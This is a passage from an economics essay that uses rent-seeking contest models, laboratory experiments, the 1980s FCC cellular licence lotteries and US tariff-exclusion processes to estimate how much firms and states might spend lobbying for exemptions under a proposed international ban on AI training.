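Hirshleifer objected to Tullock's function mainly because it never allows peace to be an equilibrium. If neither firm lobbied for the $3 billion permission, each would have an even chance and an expected gain of $1.5 billion, twice what it gets from the raffle. But a firm that spent a single dollar while its rival spent nothing would raise its chance from 50% to 100%, so each has a reason to lobby.

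Under Hirshleifer's function, that dollar barely raises a firm's chance of winning. With *k* at 0.04, the first $1 million raises it by about one percentage point. If the prize is worth $100 million, the extra chance is worth $1 million, the same as it cost, so neither firm has a reason to start lobbying. Each expects to gain $50 million, and the dissipation rate is zero. In Tullock's raffle, they would each spend $25 million. If one firm values the prize much more than the other, it may lobby alone while its rival spends nothing but keeps a small chance of winning.

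Equal firms therefore spend nothing as long as the rent is worth no more than 4/k. Above that value they again choose their spending at random, though Hirshleifer did not work out how much they would spend. They would keep at least a little of the rent on average, because even a firm that spends nothing has some chance of winning. The dissipation rate thus depends on the size of the rent, whereas in Tullock's formula it depends only on *r* and the number of contestants.

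Firms competing for the $3 billion permission would spend nothing on lobbying only if the body granting it were very hard to sway. A $100 million lead in spending could give a firm no more than about a 53% chance of winning. A panel that only checked code against a list might be that hard to sway, but a council open to political pressure almost certainly wouldn't be.

Corchón objects that in functions of this kind the chances depend on the unit used to measure spending. One can adjust *k* when switching from dollars to cents, but these functions also have a more practical problem. They imply that a $10 million lead helps a firm as much when its rival has spent $1 billion as when its rival has spent nothing, which is hard to believe. Tullock's function implies that a firm with no lobbyists has no chance against a rival with one, but officials who read every application would not automatically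 reject that firm. Tullock's function is probably the better guide for a licence worth billions, on which every serious applicant would spend something. Hirshleifer's is more plausible for small carve-outs, such as one for a minor medical use, where the applicants might apply without hiring lobbyists.

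## How does the waste change with the size and form of the prize?

When the contestants are equal, total spending is proportional to the rent in both the raffle and the all-pay auction. Five firms in a raffle for a $3 billion permission spend $2.4 billion. If the permission is worth $6 billion, they spend $4.8 billion, and the dissipation rate stays at 80%. A stricter ban that doubled the value of an exemption would therefore double the spending to win one, other things being equal.

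The rent at stake usually covers more than one year's income. If investors want a return of 10% a year, a permanent licence that earns $3 billion a year is worth $30 billion today. If there is also a 20% chance after each year that a review revokes the licence, it is worth only $10 billion. The five firms would then spend $8 billion in the raffle instead of $24 billion. But if firms compete for the licence again at the review, part of the saving is only delayed spending.

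Spending stops being proportional to the rent when contestants differ, dislike risk or run out of money, or when losers care who wins.

### When one firm has more to gain

Suppose a licence would be worth $100 million to a large firm but only $10 million to a small one, perhaps because the small firm has few chips. In a raffle between two contestants who value the prize at V1 and V2,

total spending = V1 × V2 / (V1 + V2)

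The large firm spends $8.3 million and the small one $0.8 million, or about $9.1 million in total. If both had valued the licence at $100 million, they would have spent $50 million between them. The small firm buys few tickets because it has little to gain. That gives the large firm a 91% chance of winning, which buying more tickets would hardly improve.

If the licence becomes worth $200 million to the large firm, the total rises only to $9.5 million, and it stays below $10 million however much the large firm has to gain. If instead the small firm's valuation doubles to $20 million, the total rises to $16.7 million. The waste therefore depends mostly on how much the weaker contestant has to gain. A ban that made an exemption very valuable to a single firm would add little to the lobbying, unless a rival could also profit from an exemption.

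Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used such differences to explain why so few parties compete for political favours and why they spend so little relative to the prize. With *m* active contestants, their formula for the raffle is

total spending = (m − 1) / (1/V1 + 1/V2 + … + 1/Vm)

A firm stays out if the prize is worth no more to it than the other firms would spend in total. Two firms that each value a licence at $100 million spend $50 million between them, so a firm that values it at $40 million won't compete, and neither would fifty such firms. If one large firm values the licence at $100 million and seven small firms value it at $10 million each, all eight compete, but they spend only $9.9 million in total, of which the large firm spends $8.9 million. Eight firms that each valued it at $100 million would spend $87.5 million.

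In an all-pay auction, the large firm never needs to bid more than $10 million, because the small firm won't. In the equilibrium that *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) describes, the large firm picks its bid at random between zero and $10 million. The small firm stays out 90% of the time and otherwise picks its bid the same way. On average, the large firm bids $5 million and the small firm bids $0.5 million, for a total of $5.5 million. If the licence becomes worth $200 million to the large firm, the total falls slightly, because the small firm stays out even more often.

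Two firms that value the prize equally spend twice as much in total in an all-pay auction as in a raffle. But they spend less in the auction when one firm values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as the other. So replacing a council that always chooses the highest spender with one that is harder to sway could raise total spending, because weaker applicants would have a better chance of winning.

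Officials may also favour one applicant before any lobbying begins, and Corchón describes a version of the raffle that allows for this. Suppose two firms both value a licence at $100 million, and officials would give it to one of them 90% of the time if nobody lobbied. Each firm then spends $9 million, and the favourite's chance is still 90%. The total of $18 million is much less than the $50 million they would spend if officials had no favourite, but it remains proportional to the rent.

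The leading AI developers would probably value a training licence at similar amounts, so these differences would save little in a contest among them. The savings would be larger if most applicants were much smaller than the leaders. But if the licence could be resold, small firms would lobby almost as hard as large ones, because a small firm that won it could sell it to a large one for close to $100 million.

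### When applying costs money

An applicant has to pay for lawyers, technical reports and the required disclosures before it can start to influence anyone. Call this fixed cost *F*. In a raffle, each of *n* equal contestants expects a profit of V/n² before paying it, so firms keep joining until V/n² has fallen to *F*. The number of contestants is then

n = √(V/F)

If the rent is $100 million and applying costs $1 million, ten firms apply. They spend $90 million on lobbying and $10 million on applying, which adds up to the whole rent. The total is the same for any application cost *F* small enough to attract several firms. This is again Posner's figure of 100%, but now with an explanation of how many firms compete.

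The split between lobbying and applying does change with the rent. A $4 million rent attracts two firms, which spend $2 million on lobbying and $2 million on applying. A $400 million rent attracts twenty, which spend $380 million on lobbying and $20 million on applying. Counting only the lobbying would give a dissipation rate of 50% for the small rent and 95% for the large one.

Free entry also weakens the case for officials who are hard to sway. If the decisiveness *r* is 0.5 instead of 1, Corchón's general formula gives 51 applicants for the $100 million rent instead of ten. They spend $49 million on lobbying and $51 million on applying, so the total is still $100 million. A panel that resisted lobbying would reduce waste only if something else limited the number of applications, or if the applications were useful.

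In Corchón's version, *F* is the income that a contestant could earn from productive work instead, so more people compete when such work pays less. An AI ban would lower that income for AI engineers by outlawing some of their best-paid work. Some would probably move to other software jobs, but their knowledge would also be valuable to anyone applying for an exemption.

These calculations assume that firms know how many others will compete. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison make the same assumption in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, but concede that it can fail, as in the California gold rush, when people invested too much because they couldn't tell how many others would stake claims. The first months of an AI ban might be similar. However, Hillman and Long report that when *r* is below 1, firms spend less in total if they are uncertain about the number of rivals than if they all know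 that the average number will compete. Higgins and colleagues also take the pool of potential contestants as given, so their model leaves out what firms spend to join that pool.

### Risk and budgets

A contestant who dislikes risk has a reason to hold back, because every dollar spent makes losing worse. Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, assume that a contestant's dislike of a given gamble doesn't change with its wealth. Under this assumption, risk-averse contestants always spend less than risk-neutral ones. For two equal contestants in a raffle, their model implies

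total spending = (1/a) × (1 − e^(−aV)) / (1 + e^(−aV))

where *a* measures the dislike of risk. Suppose each of two firms would accept $380 million in place of an even chance of winning $1 billion. This corresponds to *a* = 1 when *V* is in billions of dollars. The firms would spend $462 million on a $1 billion rent, compared with $500 million if they were risk-neutral. On a $10 billion rent they would spend just under $1 billion, compared with $5 billion. Their spending never exceeds $1 billion, however large the rent.

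The ceiling depends on the assumption that a company doesn't become more willing to take a given risk as it grows richer. Cornes and Hartley suggest that this may be a good approximation for small risks, but a contest for a training licence could involve very large ones. Shareholders can also spread their money across many companies, so they have less reason to worry about one failed application. Risk aversion would probably restrain a start-up that could go bankrupt more than it would a very large company.

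Risk aversion does not always reduce spending. Cornes and Hartley cite earlier work by Konrad and Schlesinger in which risk-averse contestants sometimes spend more than risk-neutral ones. Cornes and Hartley also describe a series of ever larger contests in which total spending approaches the full rent even though every contestant is risk-averse.

Spending also grows more slowly than the rent if decision-makers care less about each extra billion. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* models contestants who judge the prize separately from the cost of winning it. In one example, their valuation rises with a power of the rent. If it rises with the square root, quadrupling the rent only doubles the spending. Two contestants who value a $1 billion rent at $1 billion would together spend $500 million on it, but only $5 billion on a $100 billion rent. They would also spend $50 million on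 a $10 million rent, which is hard to believe of a firm that counts both its costs and its winnings in dollars. The assumption is more plausible for managers or ministers who want the prestige of winning.

Budgets can limit spending much more firmly. Suppose five equal firms compete in an all-pay auction for the $3 billion permission, but none can spend more than $100 million. A result that Hillman and Long report implies that all five spend the full $100 million, because the limit is below a fifth of the prize. Together they spend $500 million, or 17% of the prize. If the permission were worth $30 billion, they would still spend $500 million, which is less than 2% of the prize.

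But a legal cap on lobbying could also increase spending when one firm values the licence much more than the other. In the all-pay auction between the firms that value it at $100 million and $10 million, total spending averaged $5.5 million. If neither firm may spend more than $4 million, both spend the full $4 million, and the total rises to $8 million. The cap stops the large firm from outbidding the small one, so the small firm now has an even chance and always competes.

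### When a rival's exemption is a loss

In the contests so far, losers lose only what they spent. A state could lose much more if a rival's exemption gave the rival a military advantage. Suppose two states compete for a single exemption that is worth $10 billion to the winner and would cost the loser $30 billion. For each state, the difference between winning and losing is $40 billion, so it lobbies as it would for a prize of that size. In a raffle, each spends $10 billion, for a total of $20 billion, twice what the exemption is worth to the winner.

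More generally, if winning is worth *V* and a rival's win costs *L*, the two states spend (V + L)/2 in total. If the gain doubles to $20 billion while the possible loss stays at $30 billion, total spending rises by a quarter, to $25 billion. Even if the exemption were worth nothing to its holder, the states would spend a total of $15 billion to keep it from each other.

Baye and colleagues proved that contestants never spend more than the prize on average, but their proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that a contestant who spends nothing loses nothing. A state that stopped lobbying would lose $30 billion because its rival would win. Each state therefore keeps lobbying, even though it ends up $20 billion worse off on average, including its lobbying costs. Both would be better off if the exemption didn't exist.

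The calculation also assumes that one of the two states must get the exemption. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each avoid the loss by vetoing a rival's exemption, without seeking one themselves. A state without a veto would have to lobby one of them to block it, so fear of a rival's exemption could cause more lobbying by countries outside the Council than by its two founding members.

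Firms can suffer similar losses. Suppose each of the five firms competing for the $3 billion permission would lose $1 billion of existing business if a rival won. In a raffle they would spend $3.2 billion in total, slightly more than the permission is worth. Only losses caused by a rival's permission increase spending, so business that the ban would have destroyed anyway doesn't count.

Some contestants may care a great deal about which rival wins, and others very little. Klose and Kovenock (2012) studied all-pay contests in which the winner's identity matters to the losers, and found that centrists may together spend nothing even if they vastly outnumber radicals. Governments that would accept either an American or a Chinese exemption might similarly leave the lobbying to others.

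### Licences and definitions

One firm's lobbying success sometimes benefits others, as when a narrow definition of what is banned helps developers that did not lobby for it. The waste therefore depends as much on the form of an exemption as on its value.

Suppose ten equal firms compete in a raffle for one licence worth $10 billion. They spend $9 billion in total. Suppose instead that they lobby for a narrow definition that would be worth $1 billion to each of them. Ten other firms already hold exemptions and lobby against the change because each would lose $1 billion to the new competition. Together, the first ten firms would again gain $10 billion, but the two groups spend only $500 million between them.

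The total is so low because each firm considers only its own $1 billion stake when deciding whether to spend more, ignoring the $9 billion at stake for the rest of its group. Once a group has spent $250 million, another dollar would bring any one member less than a dollar, so nobody adds more. A single firm with $1 billion at stake would also spend $250 million. If each group had a hundred members with $1 billion at stake each, the total would still be $500 million.

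Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg analysed contests of this kind in 1990. In 1993, Baik showed that when members of a group have different amounts to gain, only the one with the most to gain pays. An industry with one dominant firm would therefore spend more. If one developer gained $4 billion from the definition and the others gained less, it alone would spend $640 million. Its opponents, with $1 billion at stake each, would spend $160 million in total.

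A trade association weakens the result by making its members share the cost. Hillman and Long note that a group can reduce free-riding if it can punish members who don't contribute, and an association can do this by withholding its services from firms that don't pay their dues. If it eliminates free-riding, its members lobby like a single firm with $10 billion at stake.

| Exemption and who lobbies | Total spending | Chance that the definition is narrowed |
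|---|---|---|
| Licence, ten separate firms | $9 billion | not applicable |
| Definition, neither side organised | $0.5 billion | 50% |
| Definition, only the beneficiaries organised | $0.9 billion | 91% |
| Definition, both sides organised | $5 billion | 50% |

If only the beneficiaries organise, spending stays low but they nearly always win. Their opponents could also be members of the public who would face more danger under the new definition and have no association to represent them. In that case the small amount wasted on lobbying would be a poor measure of the harm, most of which would come from the bad definition.

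Free-riding is also weaker when each additional unit of effort costs a firm more than the last. A chief executive can attend only so many meetings with officials, so ten chief executives can attend more meetings than one can. Corchón shows that under this assumption the larger of two groups makes the greater total effort, although each of its members does less. However, Hillman and Long cite work by Pecorino and Temimi in which a large group may contribute nothing if taking part has a fixed cost.

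The beneficiaries of a narrow definition would also compete with one another for customers, so each might gain much less than $1 billion. A developer would prefer wording that exempted only its own systems. It would pay for all the lobbying but keep the whole benefit. If several developers each sought such wording and officials accepted only one version, they would spend about as much as they would lobbying for a licence.

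Firms might also have to lobby together for the ban to allow licences at all, before competing for them. If ten firms expect to spend a total of $9 billion competing for a $10 billion licence, each expects an average profit of only $100 million. While governments were still drafting the agreement, a definition worth $1 billion to each firm would give them ten times as much reason to lobby as the chance to compete for a licence.

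## Do contestants spend what the models predict?

To test Tullock's model, a researcher must know what every contestant spent and what the prize was worth. Such data are scarce outside the laboratory, partly because, as Hillman and Long note, people deny that any rent seeking took place. In *An experimental investigation of efficient rent-seeking*, Millner and Pratt (1989) argued that real-world observations could not settle how much of a rent contestants use up, so they had people play Tullock's contest for money.

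### Millner and Pratt's experiment

In each round, the participants competed in new pairs for $8. Each participant had $12 to spend. One version of the contest was a raffle (*r* = 1), for which Tullock's formula predicts that each player spends $2. They spent $2.24 on average, so the dissipation rate was 56% instead of the predicted 50%.

In another version *r* was 3, so a player who spent twice as much as the opponent had an 89% chance of winning. The participants spent $3.34 each, or together 84% of the prize. This looked like a clear failure of the theory because Tullock's formula gives $6 each, or together 150%, but the formula doesn't hold for two players when *r* is above 2. The solution that Baye and colleagues later found puts the total between 97.5% and 100% of the prize. The participants therefore spent 12% more than the theory predicts when *r* was 1, and about 15% less when *r*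 was 3.

### Overspending in later experiments

Most later experiments found much more overspending. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) compared 30 studies of raffles between equal players. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than the theory predicts, by 10% to 256%. The median excess was 72%. *Overbidding in contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025) still describes overspending as widespread.

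The predicted dissipation rate with two players is 50%, so an excess of 72% means a rate of 86%. With four players it means 129%, so the players together spend more than the prize is worth. In several of the studies the average participant lost money. Since they could have spent nothing, these participants must have made mistakes or wanted something besides the money.

Overspending tends to be worse in larger contests. Lim, Matros and Turocy (2012) had groups of two, four and nine players compete for 1,000 units of an experimental currency:

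| Players | Predicted spending each | Actual spending each | Predicted dissipation rate | Actual dissipation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 75% | 121% |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 89% | 293% |

The models predicted that players with eight rivals would each spend 60% less than players with one, but they spent about the same. If applicants for an AI exemption responded as little to the number of rivals, waste would be greatest for exemptions open to almost anyone, such as one for medical uses.

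Individuals also differ a great deal. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) describes one experiment in which almost 80% of participants spent more than predicted. In another, each player was predicted to spend 15 to compete for a prize of 80, but the average was 26.2. Some players spent far more than others, and the same person often spent very different amounts from one round to the next. People who dislike risk or losses tend to spend less. Price and Sheremeta found that women spent 25% more than men, and that people who called religion very important in their daily lives spent 26% less.

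In a contest between a few firms, a single overspender could raise total spending a lot. Suppose two firms compete in a raffle for the $3 billion permission, and one overspends by 72%, spending $1.29 billion instead of $750 million. The other firm's best response is to cut its spending, but only to about $680 million. Together they spend $1.97 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

### Why people overspend

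Mistakes explain part of the overspending. In a 2011 experiment, Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120, for which the model predicts that each player will spend 22.5. Some players had 60 to spend and others had 40. Players choosing an amount at random would spend an average of 30 if they had 60 and 20 if they had 40. The actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0, so the players with less money didn't overspend on average. Sheremeta cautions that the players with 60 may also have spent more because they felt richer.

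Mistakes in a raffle cost little and are hard to notice. Suppose four people compete for $100 and three of them spend the predicted $18.75. The fourth can expect a profit of $6.25 by spending the same amount, or $2.50 by spending twice as much. Because each round ends in a win or a loss, players need many rounds to learn that the extra spending lowers their profit. When Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy divided the prize in proportion to spending instead of drawing a winner, players spent closer to the predicted amount. A ban that divided permitted computation among developers might likewise cause less overspending than one that awarded a single licence.

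Shogren and Baik (1991), in *Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets*, showed participants a table of the profits they could expect from their choices. Participants competed for a prize of 32 and spent 8.11 on average, close to the 8 that theory predicts. Sheremeta thinks their budget of only 24 kept them from overspending. But random choices between zero and 24 would have averaged 12, so the budget alone can't explain such a close match, and the table probably helped.

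A large AI developer could hire economists to make a similar table, but they would have to guess most of the entries. Participants in laboratory experiments know the value of the prize and exactly how spending affects their chances. Nobody would know how a new international body responds to lobbying until it had decided many cases, and by then firms might have spent several years' lobbying budgets. Firms would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes than the students in these experiments, but they would misjudge the contest itself more badly.

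Some people also enjoy winning. In a 2010 experiment, Sheremeta had players compete for a prize of 120 for 30 rounds, then for a prize of zero. More than 40% of them still spent money when the prize was zero, though some may have done so only because they thought the experimenter expected it. They tended to be the players who had spent more on the real prize. If winning is worth an extra *w* to each player, they compete as if the prize were *V* + *w*. A *w* of about $6 would raise spending on an $8 prize by 72%. An extra $6 makes no difference to a firm competing for $3 billion, but a government might value the prestige of winning at billions.

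Players may also want to do better than their rivals, even if that leaves them worse off. In one experiment, Mago and colleagues classified 67% of participants as status seekers, whose behaviour suggested that they cared about how their earnings compared with those of others. This motive may matter more for states than for firms, since a state's military power depends on what its rivals have.

Another theory is that people overestimate small chances of winning and underestimate large ones, which could explain some of the overspending in large groups. But with only two players, the usual formula for this bias implies that each spends 13% of the prize instead of 25%, whereas players in two-person experiments usually spend more than 25%.

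Across the 30 studies, participants overspent more when they had more money relative to the prize. Chowdhury and Moffatt (2017), in *A Comment On The Endowment Effect*, analysed the same data with a different statistical model and found some support for overspending that rises and then falls as that relative amount grows. Price and Sheremeta found that people spent less when they had earned their money before the contest than when the experimenter had given it to them. Executives who lobby with shareholders' money may be similarly careless, although they have to account for it afterwards.

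### Groups and larger prizes

Contestants in laboratory experiments usually spend more than the models predict, but the models are better at predicting how spending changes. As they predict, total spending generally rises with the value of the prize and the number of contestants, and falls when the contestants are unequal or the outcome depends more on luck, according to Sheremeta's 2018 review. So the models are more useful for comparing sets of rules than for predicting how much contestants will spend under any one of them.

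Contests between groups are an important exception. In experiments, groups overspend by even more than individuals do, although free-riding should keep their spending low. Larger groups also tend to beat smaller ones, even where the theory predicts the opposite. The model may therefore underestimate spending on narrow definitions. But participants in an experiment may feel loyal to their group, while AI developers on the same side of a lobbying campaign would still be competing for customers.

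The prizes in these experiments were all worth far less than a training licence. Alex Dickson and colleagues suggest that contestants overspend on small prizes but underspend on large ones, because each extra dollar matters less to them as the prize grows. This could explain why students overspend in the laboratory while political spending is often small relative to the stakes. The explanation fits individuals better than firms.

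### The cellular licence lotteries

In the 1980s, thousands of people competed for licences to run cellular telephone networks in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the use of radio frequencies, gave the licences away. Since 1927, the government had awarded such licences through hearings, at which officials compared rival applicants and decided which would best serve the public interest. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) calls these hearings wasteful and politically charged.

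The FCC divided the country into 734 cellular markets, with two licences in each. It held hearings for the first 30 markets, but holding them for every market would have taken an enormous amount of work. Congress had refused to let the FCC auction the licences, but in 1981 it allowed lotteries. The FCC used them to award the remaining 1,408 licences between 1984 and 1989.

A winner paid nothing for the licence and could sell it to a telephone company, so people with no intention of running a network applied. Each citizen could enter once per market. The FCC required applicants to prove they had the money and technical ability to build a telephone system, but firms known as application mills prepared the engineering plans and financial documents for them. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or about 280 per licence.

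The applications were probably split very unevenly between the two licences in each market. One was reserved for telephone companies that already provided wired service in the area. Where several companies qualified, they often settled among themselves and submitted a single application, according to the FCC. If nearly all the other applications were for the second licence, it attracted more than 500 applicants in the average market.

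The lotteries ended most of the political lobbying over who would get a licence, since officials no longer chose between qualified applicants. In Tullock's terms, *r* was zero, because a better application did not improve an applicant's chance of winning. But applying still cost money, and Posner's reasoning about free entry implies that applicants should have spent the whole rent on applications.

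### How much of the rent did applicants spend?

Hazlett and Robert Michaels tested this prediction in *The Cost of Rent-Seeking* (1993) by comparing what applicants spent with what the licences were worth. Coggins (1992), in *Rent Dissipation and the Social Cost of Price Policy*, reports that they found dissipation "often far from complete", even in a setting that favoured it. Hazlett later wrote that applicants probably spent between $500 million and $1 billion, and that the Treasury lost several times as much by giving the licences away.

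These totals imply that each application cost between $1,250 and $2,500 on average. If the Treasury's loss is a fair measure of what the licences were worth, and "several times" means three to five, the dissipation rate was between 20% and 33%. An applicant who spent $2,000 would have bought a chance worth $6,000 to $10,000.

It is puzzling that such a bargain didn't attract even more applicants. The limit of one entry per market stopped people who understood the odds from buying more chances. Many others would not have wanted to bet a few thousand dollars on a chance of perhaps one in 500. Applicants may also have underestimated how valuable the licences would become, since cellular telephones were new. If so, they spent a larger share of the value they expected than of the licences' eventual value.

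Del Rosal (2019), in *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs*, reviewed attempts to measure these costs outside the laboratory and also found that dissipation was far from complete in the papers that addressed the question.

For five equal firms competing in a raffle for the $3 billion permission, the theory predicts total spending of $2.4 billion. If the firms overspent by the median amount found in laboratory experiments, the total would be $4.1 billion. If they spent the same share of the prize's value as the lottery applicants did, it would be only $600 million to $1 billion. The laboratory figure is probably too high for firms, whose shareholders would object to repeated losses. The lotteries involved much larger prizes than the experiments, but extra lobbying could not help an applicant who was waiting for a draw. It could help an AI developer under the MIRI draft, because officials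 would decide each case.

A contest for a large training licence, with few possible entrants, might look more like the one between the established telephone companies, which often avoided competing by filing together. In the laboratory, Cason and colleagues found that two contestants who could talk to each other usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In experiments by Kimbrough and colleagues, pairs often settled the contest with a coin toss, even when the result was not binding. If the leading AI developers applied jointly, they could save most of the lobbying costs and share the rent. But customers would still pay the higher prices, and competition law might forbid the arrangement.

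The lotteries are a better guide to exemptions that thousands of small firms could apply for. Hazlett counts the application spending as waste because the licences changed hands afterwards anyway. Applications for an AI exemption could contain useful safety evidence, but only if someone checked it. If officials checked only that applicants had submitted the right documents, consultants would mass-produce safety reports, much as the application mills produced engineering plans.

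The lotteries provide no evidence about rivalry between states, where a rival's win can itself be a loss. Applicants who weren't drawn lost only what they had spent on applying, and no foreign government cared who ran the cellular network in a particular American town.

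## What have firms done to win exemptions from tariffs, export controls and AI rules?

Firms that want relief from a tariff, an export control or an AI law can often improve their chances by persuading an official, unlike the applicants in the cellular lotteries. Much of the evidence about how they try comes from the United States. In 2018, two American agencies began accepting requests for exemptions from new tariffs. One favoured firms with the right political connections, while the other apparently did not.

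### Tariffs on Chinese goods

In July 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which conducts trade policy for the president, began imposing tariffs of up to 25% on Chinese goods. Importers could ask USTR to exclude particular products, with a separate request for each one. USTR considered whether the product was available outside China, whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm, and whether the product mattered to "Made in China 2025", Beijing's plan for high-tech industry. It took public comments, consulted other agencies and published its decision, without a vote in Congress.

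*U.S.-China Trade* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted about 53,000 exclusion requests, of which USTR denied 87%. USTR also let three-quarters of the exclusions it had granted expire without an extension. Any importer of an excluded product could use the exclusion, including competitors who had not applied, so exclusions were more like a narrow definition than a licence. By the end of 2020, they had saved importers about $14 billion, while the government had collected almost $71 billion from the tariffs.

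Some applicants hired lobbyists or asked members of Congress for help. Meco, a Tennessee company that makes grills and furniture, spent $40,000 on lobbying USTR and won several exclusions, even though its imported parts fell under Made in China 2025. Senator Patty Murray lobbied for an exclusion for empty coffee pods. But we can't tell from these cases whether lobbying changed the decisions.

In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this with a much larger sample of 7,015 requests from publicly traded firms, of which USTR had approved 14.6%. They collected each firm's lobbying spending in the 2016 election cycle and the donations from its political action committee, a fund through which a company's staff and owners can support candidates. They then estimated how the chance of approval varied with this spending, relative to the firm's size,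 after allowing for the product, the industry and USTR's own criteria.

| Difference between requests | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| More donations to Republicans | +3.9 percentage points |
| More donations to Democrats | −3.4 points |
| More lobbying | +2.2 points |
| Substitute available outside China | −3.3 points |
| Product listed under Made in China 2025 | −67.3 points |

(In the first three rows, "more" means an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the firms' spending varied.)

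Republicans controlled the White House at the time, so the results suggest that officials rewarded the party's donors and punished donors to its opponents. The evidence that lobbying had an effect is weaker. When the model accounts for differences between the states where firms are based, the estimated effects of donations remain statistically significant, but the estimated effect of lobbying does not.

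Firms made these donations about two years before the tariffs began, and investors seem not to have expected the tariffs, so firms probably didn't donate to win exclusions. This makes the results more convincing evidence of favouritism, but it also means the study doesn't measure how much firms spent competing for exclusions.

The penalty for donating to Democrats doesn't fit Tullock's success function, in which spending more always improves a contestant's chances. Fotak and colleagues suggest that the risk of backing the wrong party may discourage firms from spending more on politics. This risk may also explain why about three-quarters of the requests from donating firms came from firms that had given to both parties. An AI developer seeking an exemption would face a similar risk if it had supported a government's opponents.

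Political spending still decided only a minority of cases. Fotak and colleagues estimate that USTR would have approved about 930 requests in their sample without it, instead of 1,024. The difference of 94 is net, because some firms lost approvals they would otherwise have won. In Tullock's terms, the contest's decisiveness was probably low, because USTR almost never approved products on the Made in China 2025 list, no matter who applied.

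The value of an exclusion is harder to establish. Share prices rose by about 0.5% around an approval, which Fotak and colleagues convert to $51 million for the median firm and about $57 billion for all the approvals in their sample. Multiplying $51 million by the number of approvals in the sample gives $52 billion. Both totals look much too high compared with the $14 billion that GAO estimates all importers saved. USTR approved about 7,000 requests in total, so the average saving was about $2 million per approved request.

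Large companies import more than small ones, and investors may have expected the exclusions to last longer than they did. But the calculation may also double count some gains. USTR announced its approvals in 37 batches, and the average firm in the study had filed 19 requests. If a firm won several approvals on the same day, the calculation counts the same rise in its share price once for each approval.

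The total cost of preparing the requests is unclear. At a guess of $10,000 each in staff time and legal fees, 53,000 requests would have cost $530 million, or about 4% of the duties saved. At $50,000 each, the share would be 19%. Even the higher guess gives a dissipation rate far below Posner's 100%.

### Steel and aluminium

The Commerce Department ran a separate exclusion process for the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that began in March 2018. Each exclusion covered a set quantity, usually for up to a year, and only for the firm that had applied, so other firms needed their own. This may be one reason the department received over 106,000 requests by November 2019, twice as many as USTR. It approved two-thirds of them, according to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs*.

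Fotak and colleagues studied 14,671 of these requests and found no relationship between political spending and approval. They attribute this to the department's greater openness and its inspector general's oversight. American metal producers could also object to a request in public, which gave officials evidence from both sides. But the department approved 89% of the requests in this sample, so political connections could not have raised a firm's chances by much.

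The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General warned in *Management Alert* (2019) that a lack of transparency in the exclusion process contributed to an appearance of improper influence. Its later audit, *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), examined 115 requests that had drawn objections. In 47 of them, reviewers recommended denial even though the objector had given incomplete information or left out something the form required.

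An objection from an American steel producer sharply reduced the chance of approval, so a producer could block a rival source of supply by submitting a form, even one that wasn't filled in properly. Because Fotak and colleagues measured the political spending of applicants but not of objectors, their result can't rule out that the metal producers had too much influence. Under an AI ban, existing licence holders might find objections a similarly easy way to keep competitors out.

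Applicants also asked for much more than they needed. By September 2021, importers had used only 9% of the steel and 11% of the aluminium that the department had approved, according to GAO. Applying cost little compared with the possible saving, so firms had good reason to apply just in case. Each unnecessary request took officials' time and probably made other firms wait longer. Requests that drew objections took 270 days on average, against the department's benchmark of 106. The department stopped accepting requests in February 2025, as GAO later noted.

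### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump imposed tariffs on imports from all of America's trading partners and exempted more than 1,000 products. He added electronics, farm products and other goods during the year. American Action Forum's *Tariff Exemptions* (2026), published by an American think tank, estimates that the exemptions covered 38% of imports. The Supreme Court struck down these tariffs in February 2026. Trump replaced them with a 10% tariff under a different law, this time exempting about 62% of imports. (Some of the exempt goods faced other tariffs instead.)

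Exemptions tended to carry over from one tariff to the next. *The product exemptions are largely identical across Section 122 and 301* (Fritz, 2026) compares the exemption lists for three tariffs that the government applied or proposed after the ruling. Of the 1,698 product lines on the lists, 1,644 appeared on all three. Annual imports of these products total $1.40 trillion, so a 10% tariff on them would cost up to $140 billion a year. A firm that gets its product onto one list may therefore be exempt from later tariffs too, which makes early lobbying more valuable.

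More than 800 companies hired new lobbyists to work on trade or tariffs in 2025, about twice the previous record, according to the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying*. One of the companies, Reyes Holdings, was paying a firm with connections to Trump $40,000 a month, according to the Examiner's *Industrial policy for K Street*.

Estimates of the total spending differ widely. Bloomberg Tax's *K Street Windfall Mounts as Firms Navigate Tariffs* (2025) put lobbying on tariffs and other trade issues at $908 million for the first half of 2025. The campaign group Groundwork Collaborative counted $14.6 million for tariff lobbying, almost three times the record set in 2018. American lobbying reports give one total for all the issues a client raised, so the larger figure probably includes a lot of spending on other subjects. The smaller figure may leave out companies that lobbied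 on tariffs along with other issues.

None of these totals links a firm's spending to an exemption it received. American Action Forum notes that big businesses such as Apple and Nvidia benefited most directly and suggests this may reflect their lobbying power. But many exemptions covered groceries such as beef and coffee, which Trump could have exempted without any lobbying because their rising prices were unpopular with voters.

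### Nvidia's licences for China

The contest over selling AI chips to China involved far fewer firms, and each had much more to gain. Since 2022, the United States has barred Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its best chips there. Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip, the H20, that fell outside the rule's definition of what was banned. The government later closed this loophole, and in April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China.

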